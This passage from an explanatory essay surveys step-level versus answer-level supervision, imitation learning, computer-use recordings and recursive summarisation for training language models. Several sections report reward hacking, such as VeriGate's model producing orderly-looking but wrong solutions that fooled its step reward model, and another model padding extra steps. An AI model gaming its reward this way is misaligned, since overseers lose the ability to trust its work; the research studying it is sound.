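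Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large reward model came second, and checking the final answer came third. Whole-solution verdicts beat answer checking largely because the large reward model could detect wrong reasoning behind a right answer. Step labels did better still because they show where the mistake is. The labeller in this experiment was itself trained on human step labels, so the result applies to human labelling only if its judgements resemble people's.

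In the same setup, the choice of solutions to label mattered a great deal. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then filled 80% of the training set with the wrong solutions it rated highest, and the rest with the highest-rated of the remaining solutions. Matching the results from this set took about 2.6 times as many labels on randomly chosen solutions. A solution that the current reward model wrongly rates highly is certain to contain something the model has not learned, so labelling it is more useful than labelling an obvious blunder. Lightman and colleagues had collected most of PRM800K on this principle, over ten rounds, so only 14% of its solutions reach the right answer. Retraining the small selecting model between rounds gave no further gain, and the process was unstable for reasons they could not identify.

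### Why the two experiments differ

The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data. They had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues, and their results at different dataset sizes suggest that a few step labels perform about as well as many answer labels, which is what the earlier experiment found. Step labels did better only as their number grew. The harder problems probably helped too, since more of the solutions were wrong. Model size was probably not the main reason, because small reward models also benefited from step labels in the controlled comparison.

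The papers also tested different things. Uesato and colleagues measured how well a model solves problems after training and whether its reasoning is sound. Lightman and colleagues measured how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions, judging each choice by the final answer alone. Their result does not show that a model would learn more if it were rewarded for each step.

### A theorem about learning from totals

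Step labels might be valuable because answers alone lack the information needed for training, or only because current training methods use the information in answers badly. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie studied this mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. In their setting, a task has H steps. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. The data records every reward under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

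Scores for whole attempts can reveal a good deal about individual steps. Suppose a task begins with move A or B, both of which lead to the same place, and ends with move C or D. In past attempts, A then C earned 0.9, A then D earned 0.4, and B then C earned 0.6. Replacing C with D lowers the score by 0.5, so B then D should earn 0.1, even though nobody has tried it. The data has to include each move but not every combination.

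Jia and colleagues generalise this idea. From a set of candidate reward functions, they pick the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any new strategy is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of recorded attempts and M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new strategy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded attempts did. Theorists had expected outcome supervision to depend instead on the ratio for whole attempts, which can be far larger. If a new strategy takes each of ten actions twice as often as the recorded attempts did, C is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence can reach 2^10, or 1,024. Learning from step rewards also depends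 on C, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder, apart from a factor that grows as a power of H.

The theorem requires that the data were collected in advance, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover whatever the new strategy will do. It does not cover a model that learns from its own new attempts, a case left to future work. To keep the bound's error fixed, the number of attempts, N, must grow with the cube of the number of steps, H. In practice, a task with twice as many steps could need eight times as many attempts.

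The result is weaker still for language models. In the example, A and B led to the same place, so their continuations could be compared. A language model's state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss training directly on preferences, that C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole attempts. Most of the theorem's advantage then disappears.

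It also treats the total as the sum of the true step rewards, which rules out a right answer with bad working. More correctness labels would not expose the $30 fudge in the hurried reconciliation, whatever algorithm used them.

### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive because they take expert time, so researchers soon looked for ways to generate them automatically. The most common method stops a solution after some step and has a model finish it several times. The step's score is the share of those continuations that reach the right answer, so a step scores 0.67 if two of three succeed. Researchers call this score a Monte Carlo label because it is estimated by random sampling. Some systems count a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. Others, such as the one in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), train the reward model to predict the score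 itself.

Scoring every step this way takes a lot of computing. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the work with a binary search for the first mistake. They tested the midpoint of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there reached the right answer, they looked for the mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128. They also saved the continuations and searched them for further mistakes, which gave them over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. With the resulting reward model and a weighted vote over many solutions, Google's Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH test problems, though some of that gain came from the voting.

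A Monte Carlo label measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which differs from whether the step is correct. In the hurried reconciliation, every continuation from the line "miscellaneous adjustment, $30" would reach $51,200, so the fudge would score 100%. On hard problems, a correct step can look wrong. If a model reaches the right answer only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail about two times in three.

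This flaw shows up on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a mathematical solution and must find the first faulty step or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd, an early dataset, scored 28.9. The gap is large, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

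Monte Carlo scores can also cause trouble when used as rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a model for its chance of success at each step can teach it a worse strategy. For example, a solution that stays at a 50% chance of success for ten steps collects a total reward of 5, while one that climbs from 50% to 60%, 80% and then 100% collects only 2.4. Rewarding the change at each step instead gives the first solution nothing and the second 0.5. They also prove that this preserves the best strategy, as long as the estimates are accurate.

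### What happens when steps earn the reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its January 2025 report on the model lists step reward models among the lab's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gave three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels are difficult to scale. A learned reward model also invites reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the whole system. DeepSeek accepted that such models are good at ranking finished answers, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested.

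*VeriGate* (2026) provides evidence for the third reason. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, using the product of the model's step scores as the only reward. The step scores rose quickly, but the share of correct answers barely moved. The trained model answered 31% of GSM8K problems correctly, against 71% for one rewarded for correct answers. Its solutions looked orderly, with numbered steps and plausible phrases, but contained basic errors. The step reward model used in training gave them an average score of 0.51, while a second one not used in training gave them 0.03. The damage was much smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters, which on every test scored within about 3 points of its counterpart rewarded for correct answers.

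The paper's own method learns from the answers alone when some attempts at a problem pass and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, because the answer check then gives no guidance. The untrained small model failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems. In these cases, each step's credit is based on its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the average for that problem, so a habit that raises all the scores equally earns no credit.

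VeriGate's reported average gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gains over ordinary answer-based training are about 3.0 and 1.6. Much of the small model's gain comes from one competition test, where it improved from 15.1% to 27.7%. On MATH, a different improvement to answer-based training that used no step scores did better than VeriGate, 44.4% to 41.6%. Step scores seem useful as a fallback, but these results don't show a large advantage.

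A second comparison favours step rewards more strongly. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. It answered 63.7% of test problems correctly when rewarded only for steps, and 53.8% when rewarded only for answers. Mixing the two rewards gave lower scores than step rewards alone. The model scored 61.1% when steps made up 90% of the reward and 49.3% when they made up 10%, which was also lower than with answer rewards alone.

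The step reward came from a program that compared each calculation with the human-written solution, so there was no learned judge for the model to exploit. The model could still raise its reward a little by writing extra steps. The step-rewarded model's solutions differed in length from the reference solution by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the answer-rewarded model. According to the abstract, step rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but the paper's own results contradict this. On 45 problems that the researchers examined, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The mixture with 90% step reward did best, at 60%. Forty-five problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that rewarding steps doesn't necessarily produce sound reasoning.

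### Finding faulty steps from answer labels

Uesato and colleagues noticed that a reward model trained on answers partly learns to judge steps. Several later methods try to extract these step judgments. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a reward model on answers and marks a step as wrong when the model's confidence drops sharply after it. That confidence is an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, so the method has the same main flaw as Monte Carlo labels.

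In September 2026, Fan and colleagues introduced a simpler method called TIPS. A language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, marks each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong. Nobody checks the step marks, but a model that looks carefully for mistakes will more often reach the right verdict, so training should reinforce careful checking. Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions, each labelled only by whether its final answer was correct.

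| Starting model | Extra training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Monte Carlo step labels | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 answer labels, AutoPSV | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 answer labels, TIPS | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 answer labels, TIPS | 85.2 |

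The scores of 85.2 and 56.5 come from different starting models, so the gap between them doesn't show that 3,200 answer labels work better than 800,000 human step labels. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model for TIPS, is newer, reasons at length before answering, and scored 60.3 with no extra training, already more than the model trained on PRM800K. The gain of 24.9 points over that starting score is the fairer measure of TIPS. Fan and colleagues did not train the same model on human step labels, so how those would compare is unknown.

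Further tests suggest that the model learned to check steps. When the researchers trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8, so better mathematics alone does not explain the gain. Training raised its score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling, but by only 0.7 when it did not. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 60 of the TIPS-trained Instruct model's judgements. The model had located the first mistake correctly in 47, and in 38 of those it had also explained the mistake correctly.

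Being better at finding mistakes did not help much in choosing answers. When the Thinking model picked the best of eight solutions, its average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 72.8% to 73.3%. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.1%.

Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, and R what the model has taken in from reading the solution before it starts to reason. P is the share of verdicts it gets wrong. The information that the written reasoning carries about the step labels, beyond what is in R, is at least

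H(D | R) − h(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the verdict before it reasons. The second, h(P), is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P, and it grows as the verdicts get worse. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the verdict is a coin flip before reasoning, so the first term is 1 bit. If the model ends up wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the third term were 0.5 bits, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

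The bound does not guarantee that the model locates any mistake. When correct steps and correct answers occur together, a correct verdict gives information about the steps, so reasoning that contained only the verdict could satisfy the bound. The evidence that the model locates mistakes comes from the experiments.

The formula is more useful for identifying where the method should struggle. This could happen if the model can guess the verdict from superficial features without checking the steps, if training fails to improve the verdicts, or if the final result depends only loosely on whether each step was correct. Fan and colleagues add a fourth case, in which the starting model can't already reason step by step. They saw this with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts kept improving during training, but its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. A version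 that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.

The third condition matters for AI agents, which work by taking actions such as searching the web or calling software tools. Fan and colleagues trained models on 2,905 agent trajectories and tested whether they could find the first bad action in other trajectories. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and by 2.5 and 4.5 points for two other models, one of which got worse on a set of research questions. An agent often fails because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, and these failures need not involve an obviously wrong step.

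In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) get step judgements from answers by training a small model to predict success from a whole solution, then dividing its prediction among the steps according to how much each contributed. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. The resulting reward model scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. Because its scores measure contribution, a harmless restatement earns little credit even though it is correct, while a step that forces the right answer by improper means, such as the miscellaneous $30, could earn a lot.

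### When to judge the steps

Uesato and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022. Use outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process-based feedback otherwise. (They also gave a safety argument for judging steps, that a model has less reason to tamper with results it isn't paid for.)

The experiments with VeriGate support the first half of the rule. Replacing a reliable answer check with learned step scores made results worse, and step scores helped mainly where the check gave no useful signal. Palandye and colleagues found an exception, where step rewards worked better even though a program could check every answer. But their program could also check every step, using human-written solutions that most tasks don't have.

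The rule also needs an addition for when a reward model chooses among finished answers. A program can check the answer to every problem in MATH, yet step labels still produced the better reward model. In real use, the reward model has to score solutions without an answer key, so having a reliable check during training doesn't settle which labels to collect.

Judging steps also requires somebody who knows what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. Engineers can measure a finished layout's power use and area, but marking each placement as right or wrong would take detailed expert knowledge of layout design.

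The requirement to be "complete" is the hardest part of the rule to apply. School mathematics nearly meets it because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. TIPS works well there for the same reason, and its smaller gains on agent tasks suggest that answer labels provide the least information about steps when the steps are only loosely connected to the answer. Human step labels should add the most on those tasks, although Fan and colleagues did not test that.

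Before paying for step labels on a large scale, a developer can measure how often outputs that pass a check still contain serious mistakes. Experts read a sample of those outputs and count the ones with a serious mistake, as Uesato and colleagues did to measure reasoning error. If accountants found that one in eight correct balances depended on an adjustment made only to force a match, the balance alone would be a poor reward. Uesato and colleagues used 200 outputs per model, which gave only a rough figure, so a close decision would need a larger sample or clearer rules about what counts as a mistake.

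## When does a model need to see a whole task carried out?

Step labels apply to work that a model has already attempted. If the model never opens the supplier's invoice, a recording of an accountant who did can show that the invoice was worth opening, but labels on the model's own steps won't.

### Learning to copy a recording

*JudgeMix* (2026), a paper on producing training data for AI agents, writes a trajectory as

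τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

Here q is the request, a_t is the action at step t, and o_t is what the agent observes afterwards, such as a new screen or an error message. When the attempt ends, a verifier scores it r(τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the reconciliation, q is the instruction to explain the gap between the statement and the ledger. One action is opening the invoice, and the observation is the amount printed on it.

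Training on trajectories usually means supervised fine-tuning, one action at a time. The model receives the history *h*, which is everything up to that point, and learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. If π(a | h) is the probability that the model gives to action *a* after that history, training reduces

loss = −Σ log π(a_t | h_t)

added up over every recorded step. A step adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Researchers call this imitation learning or behaviour cloning.

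The formula doesn't include the result r, so imitation works on tasks that nobody can score automatically. It also means the model copies bad steps as readily as good ones unless someone removes the bad ones.

### How small errors add up

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is 0.37. It would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to reach 90%. This calculation assumes mistakes are independent and any mistake makes the task fail. It underestimates the success rate if the model can notice a mistake and undo it, and overestimates it if one mistake makes the next more likely.

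Imitation is prone to the second problem because recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. Suppose the model posts the $90 correction with the wrong sign. The ledger is now off by $180, and if no recorded accountant made that mistake, the model has no example of what to do next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on how much a model's mistakes can compound when it imitates an expert. Suppose the model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over T steps, its total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the model has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps,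 isolated mistakes would add 0.1 to the loss on average, but the bound allows 10. With an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which allows every step to go wrong.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
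4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations collected along the way, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be undone, such as paying the wrong supplier, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

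DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training. For a bookkeeping task, an accountant would have to look at the model's half-finished, faulty ledgers and work out the next step in each, then do it again once the model had changed. Developers also collect preference comparisons in rounds because the model's outputs change as it trains.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth. The older analysis first bounded the average error rate per step, then assumed that any error could ruin the rest of the attempt. Foster and colleagues instead compared whole trajectories, using the logarithmic loss given above. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they found that the gap between imitator and expert is at most a constant times

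R × log(M) / N

Here R is the largest total reward a task can earn, M is the number of strategies the model could learn, and N is the number of recorded trajectories. The length of the task, T, does not appear in the formula. If a task is graded once, as pass or fail, R is 1, and long tasks need no more recordings than short ones. If every step earns its own reward, R grows in proportion to T, and so does the gap.

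Both results hold, because the older one is about how much a given error rate can hurt performance, while the newer one is about how quickly more recordings reduce the chance of straying from the expert's path at all.

The newer result depends on conditions that office recordings only partly meet. The model must use the same parameters at every step, which language models do. The expert's strategy must also be among the candidates. This condition fails if an accountant acts on a phone call that the recording doesn't include. Two accountants may also tick off the same entries in different orders. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when every step earns a reward. They also accept that an expert's corrections probably help in practice, in ways that current theory is too coarse to explain.

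### Recording people at their computers

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 recordings of people doing tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. The annotators included students, crowdworkers and staff of annotation companies. They installed a tool that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard, then chose tasks involving about 200 popular applications and websites. The average task took 18.6 steps, and the annotation cost about $20,000.

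A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The researchers' software merged these into actions, such as a click or a line of typed text, and paired each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For clicks, it used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a later one might show the pointer already on the right button and so reveal where to click.

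A model trained directly on these pairs of screenshots and actions, taken from about 27,000 trajectories, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. The full method, which added written reasoning before each action and made other changes, reached 18.5%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, wrote that reasoning afterwards from the screenshots and recorded actions. It also compared the screen before and after each action to find the annotators' mistakes. Training skipped the mistaken actions, but the reasoning for later steps could refer to them. In a separate test, this more reflective style of reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not ask for perfect demonstrations, because recordings that include people's mistakes also show how people recover from them. This partly addresses the problem that motivated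 DAgger.

Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld. Its training data also included 8,000 trajectories that AI agents had produced, so the score doesn't reflect human data alone.

The trained models were also sensitive to small changes. Even with random sampling switched off, one of the smaller models solved 20.1% of tasks in a single run but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. Differences as small as the date on the computer could change the actions it took.

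### The reasons behind the actions

A recording shows the accountant opening the invoice, but not her thought that $540 and $450 contain the same digits. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such reasoning matters by training a 4-billion-parameter model on different versions of AI trajectories from command-line tasks. The original reasoning was available for these trajectories.

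| What the model trained on | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 18.4% |
| Actions without reasoning | 3.3% |
| Actions with reconstructed reasoning | 27.0% |
| Actions with the original reasoning | 28.5% |

Training the model to copy only the actions made it much worse. Some of the decline probably occurred because the model normally reasons before acting, and this training taught it not to. Action recordings may still be useful, since older models that did little reasoning have improved a great deal by copying actions.

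To reconstruct the reasoning, Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to write a thought that could have led from the history to the recorded action, without seeing what happened later. Another model then rejected any thought that contradicted the history or would not reasonably lead to the action. Averaged over eight measures, training on the reconstructed reasoning achieved 68% of the gain from training on the original. It also lowered scores on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, because the trained models sometimes did not submit a final answer.

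A reconstructed reason may be plausible without being the one the person had. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, describes even the explanations experts give when asked as "a lossy reconstruction" of their judgement. Her example is a program that tracks apartment listings and suddenly returns nothing, with no error message, because the website has blocked it for making too many requests. An experienced engineer would suspect this and slow the program down, but the record might show only a single changed line and none of the diagnosis.

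Recordings can also miss things that were visible. *CUA-Suite* (2026) points out that occasional screenshots, like those in OpenCUA, leave out what the screen shows between actions, and offers 55 hours of continuous video instead.

Some developers turn recordings into written guidance instead of training a model on them. *Work2Skill* (2026) converted 350 human demonstrations into instructions that an agent reads while it works. On two sets of computer tasks, these instructions gave higher success rates across four AI models than the other methods tested.

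### Getting more from fewer demonstrations

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show an agent what happens when it does something the expert didn't, without asking the expert again. At each point in a recorded demonstration, the agent proposes a few other actions, tries them, and records the results, which nobody has to score.

The model trained on these records in two ways. In the first, it learned to predict the result of each action before it learned to imitate the expert. In the second, it wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trained on the explanation and the action together. For instance, if a shopper has a $20 limit and the agent clicks on a $30 red shirt, the explanation might be that the shirt is the right colour but over budget.

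Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight test environments. The table shows success rates in four of them for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Environment | Before training | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 0.0% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0% | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
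| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

On WebShop, the methods beat imitation of the full set of demonstrations while using only one eighth of it. On ALFWorld, they did so with half. They also held up better in unfamiliar settings. On altered ALFWorld tasks, the model trained by imitation fell to 63.3%, while the one that had learned to predict results fell to 78.1%.

The method depends on trying the alternatives. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what other actions would have led to, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. But the agent moves only one action away from the recorded path, so it gets little practice at recovering from a series of mistakes.

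In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories of software and research work. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 coding examples raised the score only to 47.8%, and training it on two other datasets lowered the score.

The 78 examples were unusual. They averaged 42,400 tokens each, and four doctoral students had worked on them with GPT-5, a stronger model, retrying until every task succeeded. Much of what GLM-4.5 learned may therefore have come from GPT-5. The test also resembled the training, since both used the same command-line tool and one of the ten test tasks, building the board game Gomoku, is also the paper's example of a training request.

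The gains on seven other benchmark scores were much smaller, averaging about 3 points with the tool and about 1 point without it. A few dozen excellent trajectories can apparently teach a capable model to work in a particular setting, but the results don't show that they teach much beyond it.

### Human or AI demonstrators

AI agents can now produce trajectories in large numbers, and these can sometimes replace human recordings. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained a model on 10,919 trajectories that AI agents collected by exploring scientific software. The model's success rate on ScienceBoard, a benchmark for such software, rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the reported human rate of 59.8%.

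*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) found that AI trajectories contain fewer corrections than human ones and often leave out side goals, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. A developer might be glad to lose some of these human habits, but corrections are more valuable because they show how to recover from a mistake.

A fair comparison of human and AI recordings would require training two copies of the same model, one on each kind of recording, with the same tasks. Such tests are hard to find. OpenCUA's largest model was trained on a mixture of the two kinds, and the LIMI trajectories came from people and an AI model working together.

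### Getting to a first success

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, so developers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Cai uses it to judge whether a task is worth buying. If a model fails on a single try but pass@30 is 30%, developers can train on the task. If pass@200 is zero, he considers the task "a benchmark, not a training target".

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, then

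pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A pass@30 of 30% means that each attempt has about a 1.2% chance of success, or one success in 85 attempts. A group of eight attempts would contain at least one success only 9% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. Training on such a task is possible, but most of the computing goes into failed attempts.

The second half of Cai's rule needs more care. A model with that same 1.2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 200 times in a row about 9% of the time, so 200 failures on one task don't prove that the model can't solve it. Failing 200 times on each of many tasks is much stronger evidence.

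A model that scores zero can also improve quickly once it has seen demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B completed none of the WebShop tasks before training and 47.3% after imitation, which gives reinforcement learning many successes to reward. Zhang and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning from different starting points in three environments. The model that started without demonstrations had the lowest final score in all three, and its training was unstable. Models that had learned from both demonstrations and their own experiments scored highest.

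The quality of the demonstrations matters at this stage too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared two sets of trajectories as preparation for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One was made up of complete runs by an AI agent, and the other of written solutions in which some steps had been replaced with tool calls. The complete runs gave a much stronger and more stable start.

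A model most needs to see a whole task carried out when it almost never succeeds unaided, or when nobody can score its attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 could learn mainly from its own attempts because its starting model could already solve some of the problems.

### Captured work and staged work

Cai also sorts data by where it comes from. Type 1 data captures real work as it happens, such as changes to a software project on GitHub or replays of someone's session in a business application. Type 2 data is staged by hired experts, who produce examples in a setting designed for the purpose. One supplier of such data, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

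In his 2026 conference talk, Cai said that staged data suits early training and that captured data takes a model "from twenty to eighty percent". (The corresponding sentence in his essay names Type 1 for both stages, evidently a slip.) The percentages illustrate his view and do not come from an experiment.

He argues that strong models already solve most of the coding tasks that hired experts invent, so the remaining hard tasks are in real work. He adds that datasets lose value as models improve, while a working business keeps producing new examples. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that a captured trajectory teaches a model more than a staged one of similar difficulty.

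The experiments above don't settle it either. Of the 78 requests in LIMI, 60 came from the real work of developers and researchers, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare them with invented requests. The OpenCUA recordings fall between real and staged work. The annotators performed tasks for pay, but they used their own computers and largely chose what to do.

Captured work also lacks some of the information in a staged trajectory, which starts with a stated request and usually ends with a known result (q and r in the definition). A replay of an accountant's afternoon might contain three unfinished jobs, a dozen emails and a coffee break. Somebody has to work out where each job began, what she was trying to achieve and whether she succeeded.

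Cai therefore advises buyers to look for a series of decisions about the same customer or account, with an outcome that an independent party recorded, such as an auditor's later approval of the reconciliation. He also alleges that suppliers routinely sell staged data as captured data, so buyers have to check its origin themselves.

### Permission to record

Wang and colleagues took several precautions to keep private information out of the recordings volunteers made on their computers. Volunteers signed consent forms that prohibited recording such information, and the tool uploaded nothing automatically, so they could review each recording before sending it. Staff then checked the recordings by hand, an AI model checked them again, and the researchers rejected any that contained private information. The AI model raised some false alarms, for instance when an empty password box appeared on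 screen. The researchers also acknowledge that people who understood the risks and declined to take part are missing from the data.

These precautions are harder to apply in a workplace. An accountant can agree to be recorded, but the suppliers and clients named on her screen haven't. She may also not feel free to refuse if her employer asks. Removing names gives only limited protection. Oderinwale notes that anonymity usually depends on hiding one person in a large crowd, and the crowd is small in specialised work. A company's only tax specialist would be easy to recognise from the work itself.

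The demand for such records is already causing friction. In 2026, Cai suggested that Mercor might recently have approached people who worked at AI companies to buy their Slack and Jira logs, which hold a company's internal messages and task lists. Those logs contain the words of every employee who used them, including any who did not agree to the sale.

Oderinwale describes similar disputes over software. A class action accuses Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, of recording people who weren't its users and training on their conversations without consent. Another lawsuit accuses the design company Figma of automatically enrolling customers in AI training. LinkedIn changed its terms in late 2025 to train on users' data by default. An employer that records its staff faces the same difficulty, because one person's permission doesn't cover everyone in the recording.

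A contractor who reconciles made-up accounts for made-up suppliers avoids most of these problems, so staged data has a practical advantage, even if models turn out to learn more from real work.

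## What is gained by breaking a task into parts people can check?

Human feedback depends on someone who can tell good work from bad, but some tasks take too long for anyone to judge. Judging a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, and the results of a thirty-year plan aren't known for thirty years. Decomposition avoids this problem by having people judge smaller parts of the task. In the bank reconciliation, a reviewer who checked the explanation of each leftover item would catch the miscellaneous $30.

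### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) tested this approach on books, mostly fiction, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book, usually at the fourth level.

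Labellers wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's summaries. They compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised, so they never had to read a whole book. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. Together, these took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time they needed for 100,000 small examples and comparisons.

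For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020. Each wrote a summary and rated the other labeller's and the models' summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency.

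Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors built up. A labeller who checks a summary against the summaries below it can't see a mistake already in them. Omissions accumulate too. If an important detail has an 80% chance of surviving each of four levels, it has only a 41% chance of reaching the final summary. More training at the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on each book's opening passages and the first summary combining them did about as well as one trained on every level, and the researchers could not explain why.

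Splitting the task caused other failures. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which had only that passage and some earlier summaries, reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a slow build-up of resentment may consist of details too small for any chapter summary. Which tasks can be split is an open problem, according to Wu and colleagues.

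Current models can read an average book at once, which removes one of the two reasons for splitting it. Such a book has about 120,000 tokens (200 passages of 600 tokens), nearly 60 times what GPT-3 could take in. A model that reads the whole chapter can tell that the man wants a dance. The other reason remains, because a human judge still needs 12 hours to read the book.

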